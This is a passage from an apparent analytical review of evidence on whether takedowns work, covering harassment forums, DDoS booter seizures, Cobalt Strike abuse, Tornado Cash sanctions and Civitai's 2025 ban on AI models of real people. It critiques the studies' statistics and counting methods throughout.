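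Timmerman and colleagues criticise the ban for removing technical help and pornography together, because members then rebuilt both in the same place. People who only wanted to learn the software had to go to a site that hosted sexual deepfakes. Repeated bans also convinced many members that no mainstream platform would tolerate them for long, which made them more dependent on MrDeepfakes. That dependence may have made the 2025 closure more disruptive than the first ban.

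### Why Reddit's bans and the Kiwi Farms campaign seem to disagree

Similar closures of harassment forums are better documented. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) quotes the rule behind Reddit's 2015 bans, which applied to communities that harassed individuals while their moderators did nothing. Reddit closed one of these communities, r/fatpeoplehate, on 10 June 2015. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) summarises a 2017 study of the bans by Chandrasekharan and others. Reddit quickly banned the replacement forums too. Some members left the platform, and those who stayed used less hate speech.

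Kiwi Farms is an independent forum whose members are known for harassing transgender and autistic people, among others. In August 2022, a member made a false murder report that sent armed police to a Canadian activist, who then urged technology companies to stop serving the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, dropped it on 3 September, and several other companies followed. The forum went offline for about a week in September and again in October, but came back both times.

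*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) uses a complete record of the forum's public posts since 2013. By the end of 2022, daily posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. The effect size for posts was −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that a randomly chosen day after Cloudflare's decision would have fewer posts than a randomly chosen day before it about 19 times out of 20. Activity on the forum's Telegram channels rose sharply during the outages and declined once the forum returned.

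The researchers also tracked the main rival forum, where posting did not change significantly. A general slump in harassment forums therefore probably does not explain the fall. The result also suggests that few members moved to the rival, although it is anonymous, so nobody can check individual accounts. The rival is an imperfect comparison group because it may have taken in displaced users.

Vu and colleagues report that about half of the core users stayed, compared with 13% of casual members. The 13% figure probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers seem to have counted everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have lost interest years earlier. The halving of daily users is a safer guide. The campaign also brought in 1,488 newcomers, who soon posted about as often as the core members. Searches for the forum had risen sevenfold when Cloudflare dropped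 it.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Chandrasekharan and his co-authors measured behaviour on Reddit, where one company controls every forum and can close each replacement as it appears. Their data did not cover what people did after leaving Reddit. Kiwi Farms' owner kept his own copies of the posts and could look for new suppliers, and he eventually moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. A ban can therefore remove a community from one company's platform, but a campaign against an independent site depends on many companies refusing to serve it for longer than its owner keeps trying to restore it.

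The studies also use different standards of success. Vu and colleagues call the campaign a failure because it aimed to shut the forum down, but they accept that halving the forum's activity might count as success if the aim was only to hurt it. Judged by whether the forum had fewer users, the campaign worked for at least the last four months of 2022. The drop may not have lasted, since they mention that the forum later recovered from further attacks and at some point returned to its earlier activity level.

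A community does not always shrink when it moves from a large platform to an independent site. Vu and colleagues cite research finding that members of r/The_Donald posted less, but more abusively, after they moved to their own website. Reddit's ban of r/incels in 2017 led to two independent forums that grew quickly. MrDeepfakes was quiet for three years and then grew rapidly.

The outcome seems to depend heavily on whether a site's operators are willing to keep rebuilding it. Kiwi Farms' owner replaced one supplier after another, whereas MrDeepfakes' operators announced a shutdown after losing a single provider. Some of them may have already wanted to quit. In February 2024, when members asked about a possible federal ban, a staff member replied that it would let the operators quit without feeling bad. This is only one person's comment, but it fits Vu and colleagues' conclusion that cutting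 off suppliers is unlikely to work for long unless someone also arrests or deters the people who maintain the site.

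## Before-and-after measurements: attack tools and other dual-use software

Police and technology companies have also tried to cut off services that sell attacks, and some of these campaigns included arrests. One such service is a booter, a website where customers pay, usually $10 to $20 a month, to knock other websites or home internet connections offline. Many customers are gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. The code behind many booters has leaked, so a new operator can start with someone else's program.

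Booters sell to customers around the world, so when police close one, researchers rarely have an unaffected group to compare with. Instead, they usually compare the number of attacks before and after the closure.

### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after an event. The researcher fits a trend to the earlier measurements, projects it forward and compares the projection with what happened. Without the projection, growth can hide an effect. If attacks had been growing by 1% a week and then stayed level for 20 weeks after a ban, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though attacks would be about 18% below the trend.

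Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, applied this method to weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. Slightly simplified, their model is

ln(expected attacks in week *t*) = *a* + *bt* + *s* + *d*,

where *s* is an adjustment for the time of year and *d* applies only in the weeks when an event seems to have had an effect. They estimated *a* at 10.289 and *b* at 0.010, so attacks started at roughly 29,000 a week and grew by 1% a week. For the weeks after the hacking forum HackForums banned booter advertising, *d* was −0.360. Since e^−0.360 is about 0.70, attacks were 30% lower than the model would otherwise predict. The ban came about 21 weeks into the series. Leaving out the seasonal adjustment, the model gives about 36,000 attacks a week at that point without the ban and 25,000 with it.

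The projection is a good estimate of what would have happened without the ban only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else affected attacks at the same time. A synthetic control can account for a shock that also affects the comparison groups. With an interrupted time series, a researcher could easily mistake that shock for an effect of the ban.

To count attacks, Collier and colleagues used honeypots, computers that imitate the badly configured servers that booters exploit. In a reflection attack, the booter sends such a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. A honeypot that receives such a request records the intended victim's address. The researchers also collected the running attack totals that booters publish on their websites.

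Partial logs from Webstresser, a large booter, show why both sources were needed. The honeypots had recorded at least 97% of its attacks that used three common methods, but only a third of its attacks overall. If booters change methods, honeypot counts can fall while the attacks continue.

### HackForums bans booter advertising

HackForums, then the largest hacking forum, removed its booter section and banned booter adverts on 28 October 2016, after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. Dozens of booters had advertised there, and sellers paid up to $60 a week for the best positions, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Allison Nixon of the security company Flashpoint predicted that gamers would be less likely to come across booters and think it was fine to use them.

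Attacks worldwide then stayed 30% below the projection for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the police actions that Collier and colleagues studied. They fell by 48% in the UK and 52% in France for 15 weeks, by 30% in the United States for seven weeks, and not at all in Poland. A replacement forum opened a few months later and had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018.

The forum's ban did not take any booter offline, so if it caused the fall, it probably did so by making booters harder to find and compare. But police had also arrested the alleged owners of vDOS, a large booter, in September 2016. In early December, in the middle of the 13 weeks, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users. The ban may have started the fall and the arrests prolonged it.

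Some evidence points the other way. *See No Evil, Hear No Evil* (Yue, Wang and Hui) found that a 1% increase in HackForums discussion of such attacks reduced the number of victims by 0.03–0.12%. If that relationship held for large changes, halving the discussion would increase the number of victims by 2–9%. Both findings could be right, because general discussion may include advice on defence, while the ban removed adverts and a place to compare services.

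### Arrests and seizures up to 2018

Collier and colleagues found five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the number their model predicted, then matched each period to a known event. Multiplying each percentage drop by its length in weeks gives the number of weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen.

| Start | Matching event | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
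|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums bans booter adverts | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017 | Court sentences a man over vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018 | Police seize Webstresser | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| October 2018 | Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack program | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2018 | FBI seizes 15 domain names | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

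Webstresser was the biggest booter when police seized it, but attacks fell only after two weeks and recovered three weeks later. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police's leading role. The FBI operation in December 2018 took seven working booters offline at once, including two of the three largest, and police arrested three operators. According to the booters' own totals, attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

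This contrast suggests that closing several large booters works better than closing one. However, the October 2018 row is a reason for caution. It shows the largest fall in attacks, which followed a sentence of six months' home confinement and community service. Court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, so something else may have caused this fall.

That fall also lasted until almost exactly the day the FBI acted, so attacks were already about 40% below the projection before the seizures, compared with 32% below it afterwards. Judging by the honeypots alone, the FBI may have acted during an existing slump. The booters' own totals are better evidence for an effect, because they dropped sharply just after the seizures. A separate team that measured internet traffic also found a reduction, though a smaller one.

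Christmas also complicates the results, because each of the three Christmases in the data falls within one of the five periods, so the model has no ordinary Christmas for comparison. The holiday cannot explain a drop that began in October or one that lasted until the end of February, but it could have made either look larger or smaller. Choosing the periods after looking at the data also makes the results seem more certain than they are.

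One British campaign allows a better comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. The slope of the UK trend in attacks fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. A worldwide change in the booter market should have affected both countries. UK attacks began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mainly discouraged new users.

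### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, police tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 domains from the 48 largest booters they could reach. This took about half of all working booters offline. On 5 May 2023, they seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that after the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 came back after the May seizures, typically within two days. Most used almost the same name as before, but the sites that returned after the December seizures had 80–90% fewer visits than the originals.

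The number of attacks recovered much faster than the number of visits to these sites. The table gives approximate weekly attacks just before and after the December seizures in four datasets, with the model's estimates as percentages. The last column gives the model's estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

| Source of data | Before | After | Modelled change | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
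| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, a security company (only the type of traffic booters mostly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Vu and colleagues estimate the fall at 20–40% and say it lasted about six weeks at most. In two of the four sources, attacks had fallen by about as much the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. The researchers accept that their estimate is an upper bound that may include a holiday effect. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval for the Hopscotch honeypots that runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall. None of the sources shows a significant change after the May seizures.

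Displacement probably explains why attacks recovered even though the returning sites saw little use. Two booters that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones opened. Customers may also have switched to other methods of attack.

Many customers did not seem to have an alternative in mind. Of the 653,107 internet addresses from which people tried to reach a seized site, 75% tried only one such site. Some visitors may have known a booter that police had missed, and one person can use several addresses. The seizures did lasting damage to individual businesses, and 23 of the 48 never returned, but they didn't reduce the total number of attacks for long.

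### Counting unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security staff use to test a network's defences by imitating a break-in. Criminals use cracked copies, which work without a licence, to break into networks. They need a server that stays online to send instructions to the computers they infect.

Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, first asked social networks and file hosts to remove the cracked copies. Bob Erdman of Fortra said in TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse* that when the company got two Telegram channels closed, three Twitter feeds would start sharing the files. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that in March 2023 an American court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information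 about attacks, to act against the servers. The partners now send hosting companies repeated notices until the servers go offline.

Two years later, Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%. The partners had also seized more than 200 domain names, and a police operation in July 2024 had led hosts to take down 593 of 690 suspect addresses. Fortra did not explain in the announcement how it counted copies, but Erdman told TechTarget that the 80% refers to the number of systems the partners see each day. The figure therefore measures the fall in servers online and leaves out anyone who has a cracked copy but isn't running a server that day.

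A daily count depends on how many servers criminals start and how long each one lasts. If they start 20 a day and each stays online for 35 days, 700 are running on a typical day. If hosts begin to remove each server after seven days, the count falls by 80%, to 140, even though criminals still start 20 a day. Fortra says the average time between detection and removal has fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, but it does not give the earlier average, so nobody outside the partnership can tell how much of the reported 80% fall comes from faster removal. Faster removal is still useful, because criminals lose contact with infected computers when a server disappears.

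Outside counts do not show a similar fall. The security company Recorded Future detected 65% more Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 than in 2023, according to its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025). Both figures could be correct. If Recorded Future counts every server it detects during a year, a criminal who replaces a server each week adds about 50 to its total but only one to Fortra's daily count. Recorded Future had also improved its detection methods, and it may have included licensed customers' servers, which Fortra leaves out.

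Server counts can also be badly misleading. The internet-scanning company Censys reported in *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* that the number of Cobalt Strike servers on one network rose from two to 407 within two weeks in December 2025. It concluded that probably only three or four physical machines were behind the surge.

Some attackers seem to have switched to substitutes. Recorded Future found that use of two rival programs, Sliver and Brute Ratel C4, rose sharply in 2024, and thought the pressure on Cobalt Strike was partly responsible. Erdman also reported an increase in similar tools. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running such tools fell from about two-thirds to just over half in 2025, while detections of it fell only slightly. Total detections of these tools must therefore have grown, perhaps by as much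 as a third, although Recorded Future was also tracking more tools than before.

The 80% figure compares only two dates, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. A count of victims would be more useful. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* says that the number of infected addresses "plummeted" after the court order, but gives no figures. The campaign has probably made cracked copies harder to use, but the evidence does not establish that attacks fell by close to 80%.

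### Tornado Cash: a program nobody could switch off

Payments on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum are public, but Tornado Cash makes them harder to trace. A user pays a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraws the same sum to a new address, so observers cannot easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. The pools run on Ethereum itself, and since 2020 nobody, including the developers, has been able to change or stop them.

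On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which it said criminals had used to launder more than $7 billion. GitHub took down the program's code the same month. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly transactions fell by 72%. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307, and activity stayed low through December 2023, when the data ended.

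However, the amount of money in the pools recovered, and it passed its earlier level in every pool size except the largest. A pool can fill up even with few users, as long as they deposit more than they withdraw, and a fuller pool hides its users better. The tool still worked for those who remained, even though the sanctions drove away most of the activity.

Brownworth and colleagues compare averages before and after the sanctions instead of projecting a trend. They call their analysis of the pools a difference-in-differences, a method that normally needs an unaffected group, but the sanctions covered every pool. They also do not adjust the transaction figures for cryptocurrency market conditions. The sudden drop in August 2022 is therefore stronger evidence of an effect than the 72% figure.

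Most of the initial drop was probably due to the sanctions and the companies that responded to them. The study does not estimate the effect of GitHub's decision, and the two events were too close together to separate by date. However, people did not need GitHub to use Tornado Cash, because the pools were already running. Most of them needed a website to reach the pools and an exchange to trade their cryptocurrency. After the sanctions, the main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some exchanges began to block transactions with its addresses. These changes could reduce use immediately, while removing the code would mainly have hindered developers who wanted to improve the program or rebuild its website, and so would have taken longer to affect users.

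A later court case gives separate evidence about legal risk. Builders, the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, can leave out any transaction they choose. Many kept including Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions, but several large builders stopped after a court ruled in the Treasury's favour in August 2023. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that contained such transactions. GitHub's removal of the code a year earlier cannot explain that change.

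### Why some effects lasted longer

As with the piracy blocks, the effect of a takedown seems to depend more on the alternatives that remain than on the number of sites closed. Attacks stayed low for ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 domains in 2018, but for no more than six weeks after police seized 49 in 2022. The 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, while the two largest survived the 2022 operation.

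Repeating an action is not enough either. The May 2023 seizures came less than five months after the previous round and had no clear effect on attacks. Continuous pressure may work better. UK attacks did not grow during the six months that the British adverts ran. The Cobalt Strike partners also send notices continuously, though the results are less certain.

Legal risk seems to work best when it affects companies that many users depend on. An exchange has a lot to lose by defying the Treasury, whereas a teenager who rents a booter may not hear that a court has sentenced its owner. But legal action against users is not always necessary, since the longest fall in attacks followed a forum's decision to stop carrying adverts.

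The best-supported explanation is that users depended on a central service. Many customers found booters through HackForums, and most people reached Tornado Cash through exchanges and websites. Payment companies can have a similar effect. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS that found only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its owners.

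Like the piracy blocks, this pressure works best on people who have to keep returning to a site, such as a booter's customers, who need it for every attack. Fortra's early attempts to remove cracked copies from file hosts are the closest of these cases to a ban on downloads. Erdman described them as "a bit of whack-a-mole".

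## Counts of models on sharing sites: the Civitai ban and its aftermath

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people is a closer test of whether removing downloads works, because users need to download a LoRA only once. Researchers had counted such models on Civitai a few months before the ban, and others later looked for copies on other sites. Their studies give many figures for how many models exist and where, but very few for how many people still get them.

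### What Civitai offered before the ban

Civitai had 12–13 million visitors a month by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, 2026). Its rules forbade sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. Users could download a model of a person's face and another for a sexual act and combine the two on their own computers (Maiberg, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 2025).

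In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the supply of deepfake models from metadata (the tags, names and descriptions that uploaders attach to their models), without generating any images. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", a label used almost exclusively for realistic imitations of identifiable people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022.

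The tag is only as reliable as the people who apply it, but a second count was almost the same. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found 33,804 add-ons flagged "person of interest" on Civitai on 19 January 2025, about 15% of the site's total. Both counts rely on Civitai's records, so both would miss a model of a classmate that its uploader had labelled as something else.

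Metadata is a poor guide to what people did with the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", and the site's rules gave them reason to avoid explicit tags. Download counts don't show how many people used the models either, because one person may collect hundreds. The 100 most popular models had about 14,300 downloads each, while the rest averaged about 390.

Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 fairly popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face. All were variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open image models. About 96% of the models of real people depicted women.

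| Site and model family | Models checked | Models of real people | Downloads of those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) | 759,049 in total |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) | 721,705 in total |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 2,280 a month |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 75,632 a month |

The Civitai ban could affect roughly 88% of the downloads visible on Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai's 14.9 million downloads over 26 months average about 573,000 a month, compared with about 78,000 a month on Hugging Face. The true share could be higher or lower, because Civitai's downloads grew rapidly over that period, the Hugging Face search left out little-used models, and neither figure covers other hosts.

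In the model of bans described earlier, the ban reduces new downloads by *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is about 88% here and *r* is the fraction of Civitai's users who find the models elsewhere. Downloads would fall by 79% if one in ten of Civitai's users found another source, but by only 9% if nine in ten did. The effect of the ban depends mostly on *r*, which none of the counts made before the ban could measure.

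### Two sets of rules, a month apart

Civitai announced new content rules on 23 April 2025, after pressure from payment processors. The rules banned content showing incest, self-harm and some fetishes, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Models of real people stayed on the site, but Civitai made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them.

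This did not satisfy the payment company. On 20 May, Civitai announced that its provider had cut it off, which left it unable to take card payments. Two days later, it said it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban included harmless pictures and any fan art of a film character that showed the actor. In its *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai said that specialist payment companies required the removal before they would continue talks, and that the removal had to be finished that week.

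The payment companies' deadline explains the timing of the ban much better than the two laws Civitai also mentioned, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law that week, but it does not cover models, and its removal requirement would not take effect for another year.

Two earlier events complicate any measurement of the ban's effect. Civitai made the models less visible a month before it removed them, so a study that treats all of May as "before" would miss part of the effect. MrDeepfakes also closed in early May, between the two announcements, and some of its users may then have looked for tools to make their own images.

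The warnings gave people time to make copies. Volunteers started to organise an archive in early May, when Civitai said it would have to change its policies, and worked faster after Civitai announced the ban. However, only the original uploaders had a short period to retrieve their files, and Civitai hid many models from everyone else sooner than the volunteers had expected. One of them told Maiberg that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". Members of a Telegram channel urged each other to save what they could, then complained that the models had already gone.

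One volunteer's remark is weak evidence, but a sudden removal plausibly leaves fewer copies than one announced long in advance. The choice of other hosts was shrinking too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival site also restricted models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors.

### Five thousand copies on Hugging Face

By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter compared a list of models Civitai had deleted, which Wagner and Cetinic gave him, with the volunteers' index of their copies.

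Wagner and Cetinic's list contained at least 50,000 models deleted from Civitai, and 5,000 copies of them, an estimated 10%, had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The share would be about 14% if calculated from the roughly 35,000 models of real people on Civitai in December 2024, but the copies came from the longer list. Growth probably explains much of the difference between the two totals. Users were uploading nearly 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month in December, and at that rate the total would have reached roughly 46,000 by the time of the ban. The ban's wide scope may account for the rest.

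Even so, 10% is only a minimum for the share that survived somewhere, because it leaves out copies on other hosts and private computers, and anything the volunteers uploaded later. Medeiros and colleagues also recorded a brief rise in mentions of such resources on 4chan in July and August 2025.

The surviving models may also have been more popular than the deleted ones. The 100 most downloaded models made up 0.3% of the "Celebrity" models in December 2024 but about 10% of the downloads. If the volunteers saved the best-known models first, 10% of the files could have met much more than 10% of the demand. This is a guess, because nobody has published a list of the copies with their earlier download counts.

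A file that survives may still be hard to find. Volunteers gave the copies on Hugging Face generic names, so searching there for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to know about the volunteers' index. The volunteers' chat server had hundreds of members in July, whereas millions of people had visited Civitai each month. Most of those visitors were not looking for models of real people, but a casual visitor who was could have searched for a name. The ban may therefore have deterred beginners even when copies of the model they wanted survived.

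The generic names also make the models harder for researchers to count. Hawkins and colleagues found models of real people by reading names and tags, and the same search of Hugging Face after the ban would have missed most of the new copies. A fall in the number of openly labelled models could mean that there were fewer models of real people, or only that uploaders had stopped labelling them.

Hugging Face did not reply when 404 Media asked whether it would remove the copies. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause in Hugging Face's rules against content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and thought that all the models of real people they found on the site probably broke it. 404 Media, writing in July, found a ban on sexual content without consent but nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. The company may have changed the policy in between,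 or the two may have read it differently.

Hugging Face later removed some of the models, but slowly. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some stayed online for nearly five months despite several removal requests, and others were still accessible after removals. It credits 404 Media for the five-month figure, but 404 Media's July article appeared only about two months after the ban, so the figure must come from somewhere else. The evidence that removal was slow and incomplete is stronger than the evidence for the exact delay.

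*Video Deepfake Abuse* also reports a search of Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026, a year after the ban. Seven words that often appear in the names of abusive models produced more than 29,000 results. Some were ordinary words such as "girl" and "realistic", so many of the results may be models of invented people. There is no matching search from before the ban, so the figure cannot show whether the number had risen or fallen.

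### What the percentages in *Monet* mean

The largest count of harmful models since the ban is by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight model-sharing sites with 99 keywords taken from the sites' own rules, such as "nudify" and "weapon". They then used a language model to judge from each description whether the uploader was advertising something that at least one of the sites prohibited or restricted. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 entries.

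Most of these entries have little to do with the ban on real people. About 76% involve sex or nudity, often of invented characters, and 38% may infringe copyright or other intellectual property rights. An entry can belong to several categories. Only 935 entries, or 3.9%, are models of real people. The true number is probably higher, because uploaders sometimes disguise names and the language model did not always recognise them. Even so, a change in the total would reveal very little about models of real people.

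Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the entries are "mirrored" across sites. The researchers counted each copy as a separate entry, so this figure is the share of entries that are copies (9,760 in all), not the share of harmful models that have a backup. If users copied ten of 60 original models to four other sites each, 40% of the resulting 100 entries would be copies, but only ten of the 60 originals, or 17%, would have a backup.

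One archive site accounts for 8,318 of the 9,760 copies. It lists models from many sites, and Wang and colleagues classed everything on it as a copy. On the other seven sites, only 1,442 of the 15,629 entries, or about 9%, were labeled as copies. The headline percentage therefore reflects the size of one archive more than a general habit of backing up models.

The archive is also partly a directory, like kino.to, the German piracy site that mostly linked to films on other hosts. About 68% of its entries had a direct download link to Civitai, which would presumably stop working if Civitai deleted the file. A quarter of the entries, 2,099, linked to copies on Hugging Face, which could survive a removal from Civitai.

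#### Twelve per cent of what?

Civitai had removed the originals of 997 models that were still accessible through the archive. Wang and colleagues give this as 11.99%, which is the share of the archive's 8,318 entries. To find the share of removed models that survived in the archive, one would have to divide by the number of comparable models that Civitai removed.

The share of harmful models that the archive preserved depends heavily on how many Civitai removed, which is unknown. The archive would have preserved about half if Civitai had removed 2,000, but only about 5% if it had removed 20,000. Dividing 997 by the 50,000 deleted models of real people would not give the right share either, because the 997 include every kind of harmful model and Wang and colleagues do not say how many depict real people. Some uploaders may also have deleted their own models.

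Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, report a much higher figure for a different group of models. They followed 4chan's Adult Requests board for 41 days from late January 2026. Users shared nearly all the sexual models there through one archive, and the original sites had deleted 63% of those models at least once. People have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, which probably explains much of the gap between 63% and 12%.

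The 63% is not a survival rate either, because deleted models that had vanished completely could not appear in the discussion. The result does establish that removed models were still reaching some users in early 2026. In the simple model, this means *r* was above zero, but the study cannot show how far above.

#### Few accounts, many files

Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to Hugging Face and found 3,820 model files in 942 repositories, uploaded by only 424 accounts. This concentration helps the people who preserve the models, but it also makes the files easier to remove. Hugging Face could delete all 3,820 by acting against those accounts, whereas removing copies spread over hundreds of independent hosts would require every host to act.

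Finding them would take some work. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report content that breaks its rules. Users are unlikely to report an unlabelled file in a folder of thousands. The company could instead compare files by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash whatever their names. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they have banned, so that each site can recognise copies.

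Removal might still not last. Wang and colleagues found two repositories on the same site with identical sets of 9,982 files from the collection. Anyone with a private copy could also upload it again from a new account, and a small change to a file changes its hash. A shared list of hashes would therefore work best against people who upload files in bulk without altering them, which is what many of these accounts seem to have done.

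### The spike of 24 April 2025

New entries in the archive *Monet* rose sharply in April 2025. *Monet* held 62% of all entries created that month, and 79% of those came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced new content rules. Wang and colleagues call this a sudden, large-scale migration from Civitai to the archive.

They do not give the number of models that arrived that day, but their other figures imply a minimum. Civitai had 451 new entries in April. If those were the only new entries outside the archive, they would be the remaining 38% of the month's total, and that total would be about 1,180. The archive would then have about 730 new entries, about 580 of them from 24 April. Other sites probably had new entries too, which would make the real number higher.

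Hundreds of models can move in one day if many developers react to the news at once, or if one person runs a program that copies them. The second explanation seems more likely. The archive gathers models from other sites, so its dates may record when it imported a model rather than when a developer decided to move. The spike also came before the volunteers' archiving effort, which 404 Media dates to May.

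A bulk import could still have been a reaction to the new rules, since the archive's operator may have read the announcement and decided to save the models at risk. In that case the rules led to more copying, as removals elsewhere have done, but did not cause developers to leave Civitai. The original upload dates and the accounts involved would help distinguish an import from a mass departure. If the models had been on Civitai for months and their developers kept posting there, the evidence would point to an import rather than a migration.

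The number of new entries on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the April rules had little impact on uploads there. This evidence is weak because they collected data up to May 2026 and could not count models that Civitai had deleted before they searched. Suppose uploaders posted 900 harmful models in April and 500 in May, and Civitai later deleted 449 of the April models and 54 of the May models. The remaining models would number 451 and 446, even though uploads had fallen by almost half.

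For the same reason, the figures cannot measure the effect of the ban on models of real people. The ban took effect late in May and applied to old models as well as new ones, so Civitai would have deleted most models of real people from both months' uploads before the researchers looked. Counting the models left on a site cannot easily distinguish fewer uploads from more deletions. To do that, researchers would need to save the list of new models every day, before moderators review them.

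### What paid requests reveal about demand

Civitai also let users offer money for a model or image they wanted made. These requests are evidence of what people wanted and could not easily get, whereas the number of models on a site also depends on how many people enjoy making them. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and identified 323 (6.7%) that asked for depictions of real people, 289 of which targeted women.

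Most people who asked for a model or image wanted something they could reuse. Across all subjects, 2,984 of the requests were for LoRAs, twice as many as for finished images. Prices averaged about $5 to $6, and 84% of the requests had led to an award by the time the data were collected, so someone who couldn't find a specific model could usually pay to have it made.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, but this probably understates the interest in sexual images. A buyer could ask for a non-sexual model of an actress and combine it with a sexual one later. Ghosh and colleagues also used a language model that rejected very explicit pictures. For requests with adult images, it processed only the titles and descriptions, so it could have missed requests that identified the target only in a picture.

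The 323 paid requests amount to about 21 a month, a tiny part of the supply compared with nearly 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024. Most users had no reason to pay when the site offered tens of thousands of models for free, so the small number of paid requests does not mean that demand was low. That number could have risen once the free models disappeared.

Civitai had already tried a narrower ban in August 2024, when it prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people. Such requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. Civitai was supposed to put a notice on requests involving real people, but 10 of the 24 sexual ones had no notice.

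All of these data predate the May 2025 ban, so they provide a baseline for demand but cannot show how the ban affected it. If the ban made free models hard to find, some users should have been willing to pay for a replacement, and requests or prices should have risen. Researchers would have to look beyond Civitai, since buyers could move to other sites. Wang and colleagues found one network of 668 models whose promoters displayed a price list and 914 completed commissions, mainly for pornography and fictional characters. The same kind of business could easily supply models of real people.

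### Counting the same models before and after

The counts do not show whether fewer people obtained a model of a real person after May 2025 than would have without the ban. The best available test would compare downloads of the same models across every host before and after the ban. Researchers could take Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, use hashes to find exact copies, and add up each model's downloads on all hosts.

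They would also need a comparison group, because interest in any model changes over time. LoRAs of cartoon characters that Civitai did not ban would be a reasonable choice, if they were of similar age and popularity. Let *D*₀ and *D*₁ be weekly downloads of the banned models before and after the ban, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ the same for the comparison group. The estimated change is

(*D*₁/*D*₀) ÷ (*C*₁/*C*₀) − 1.

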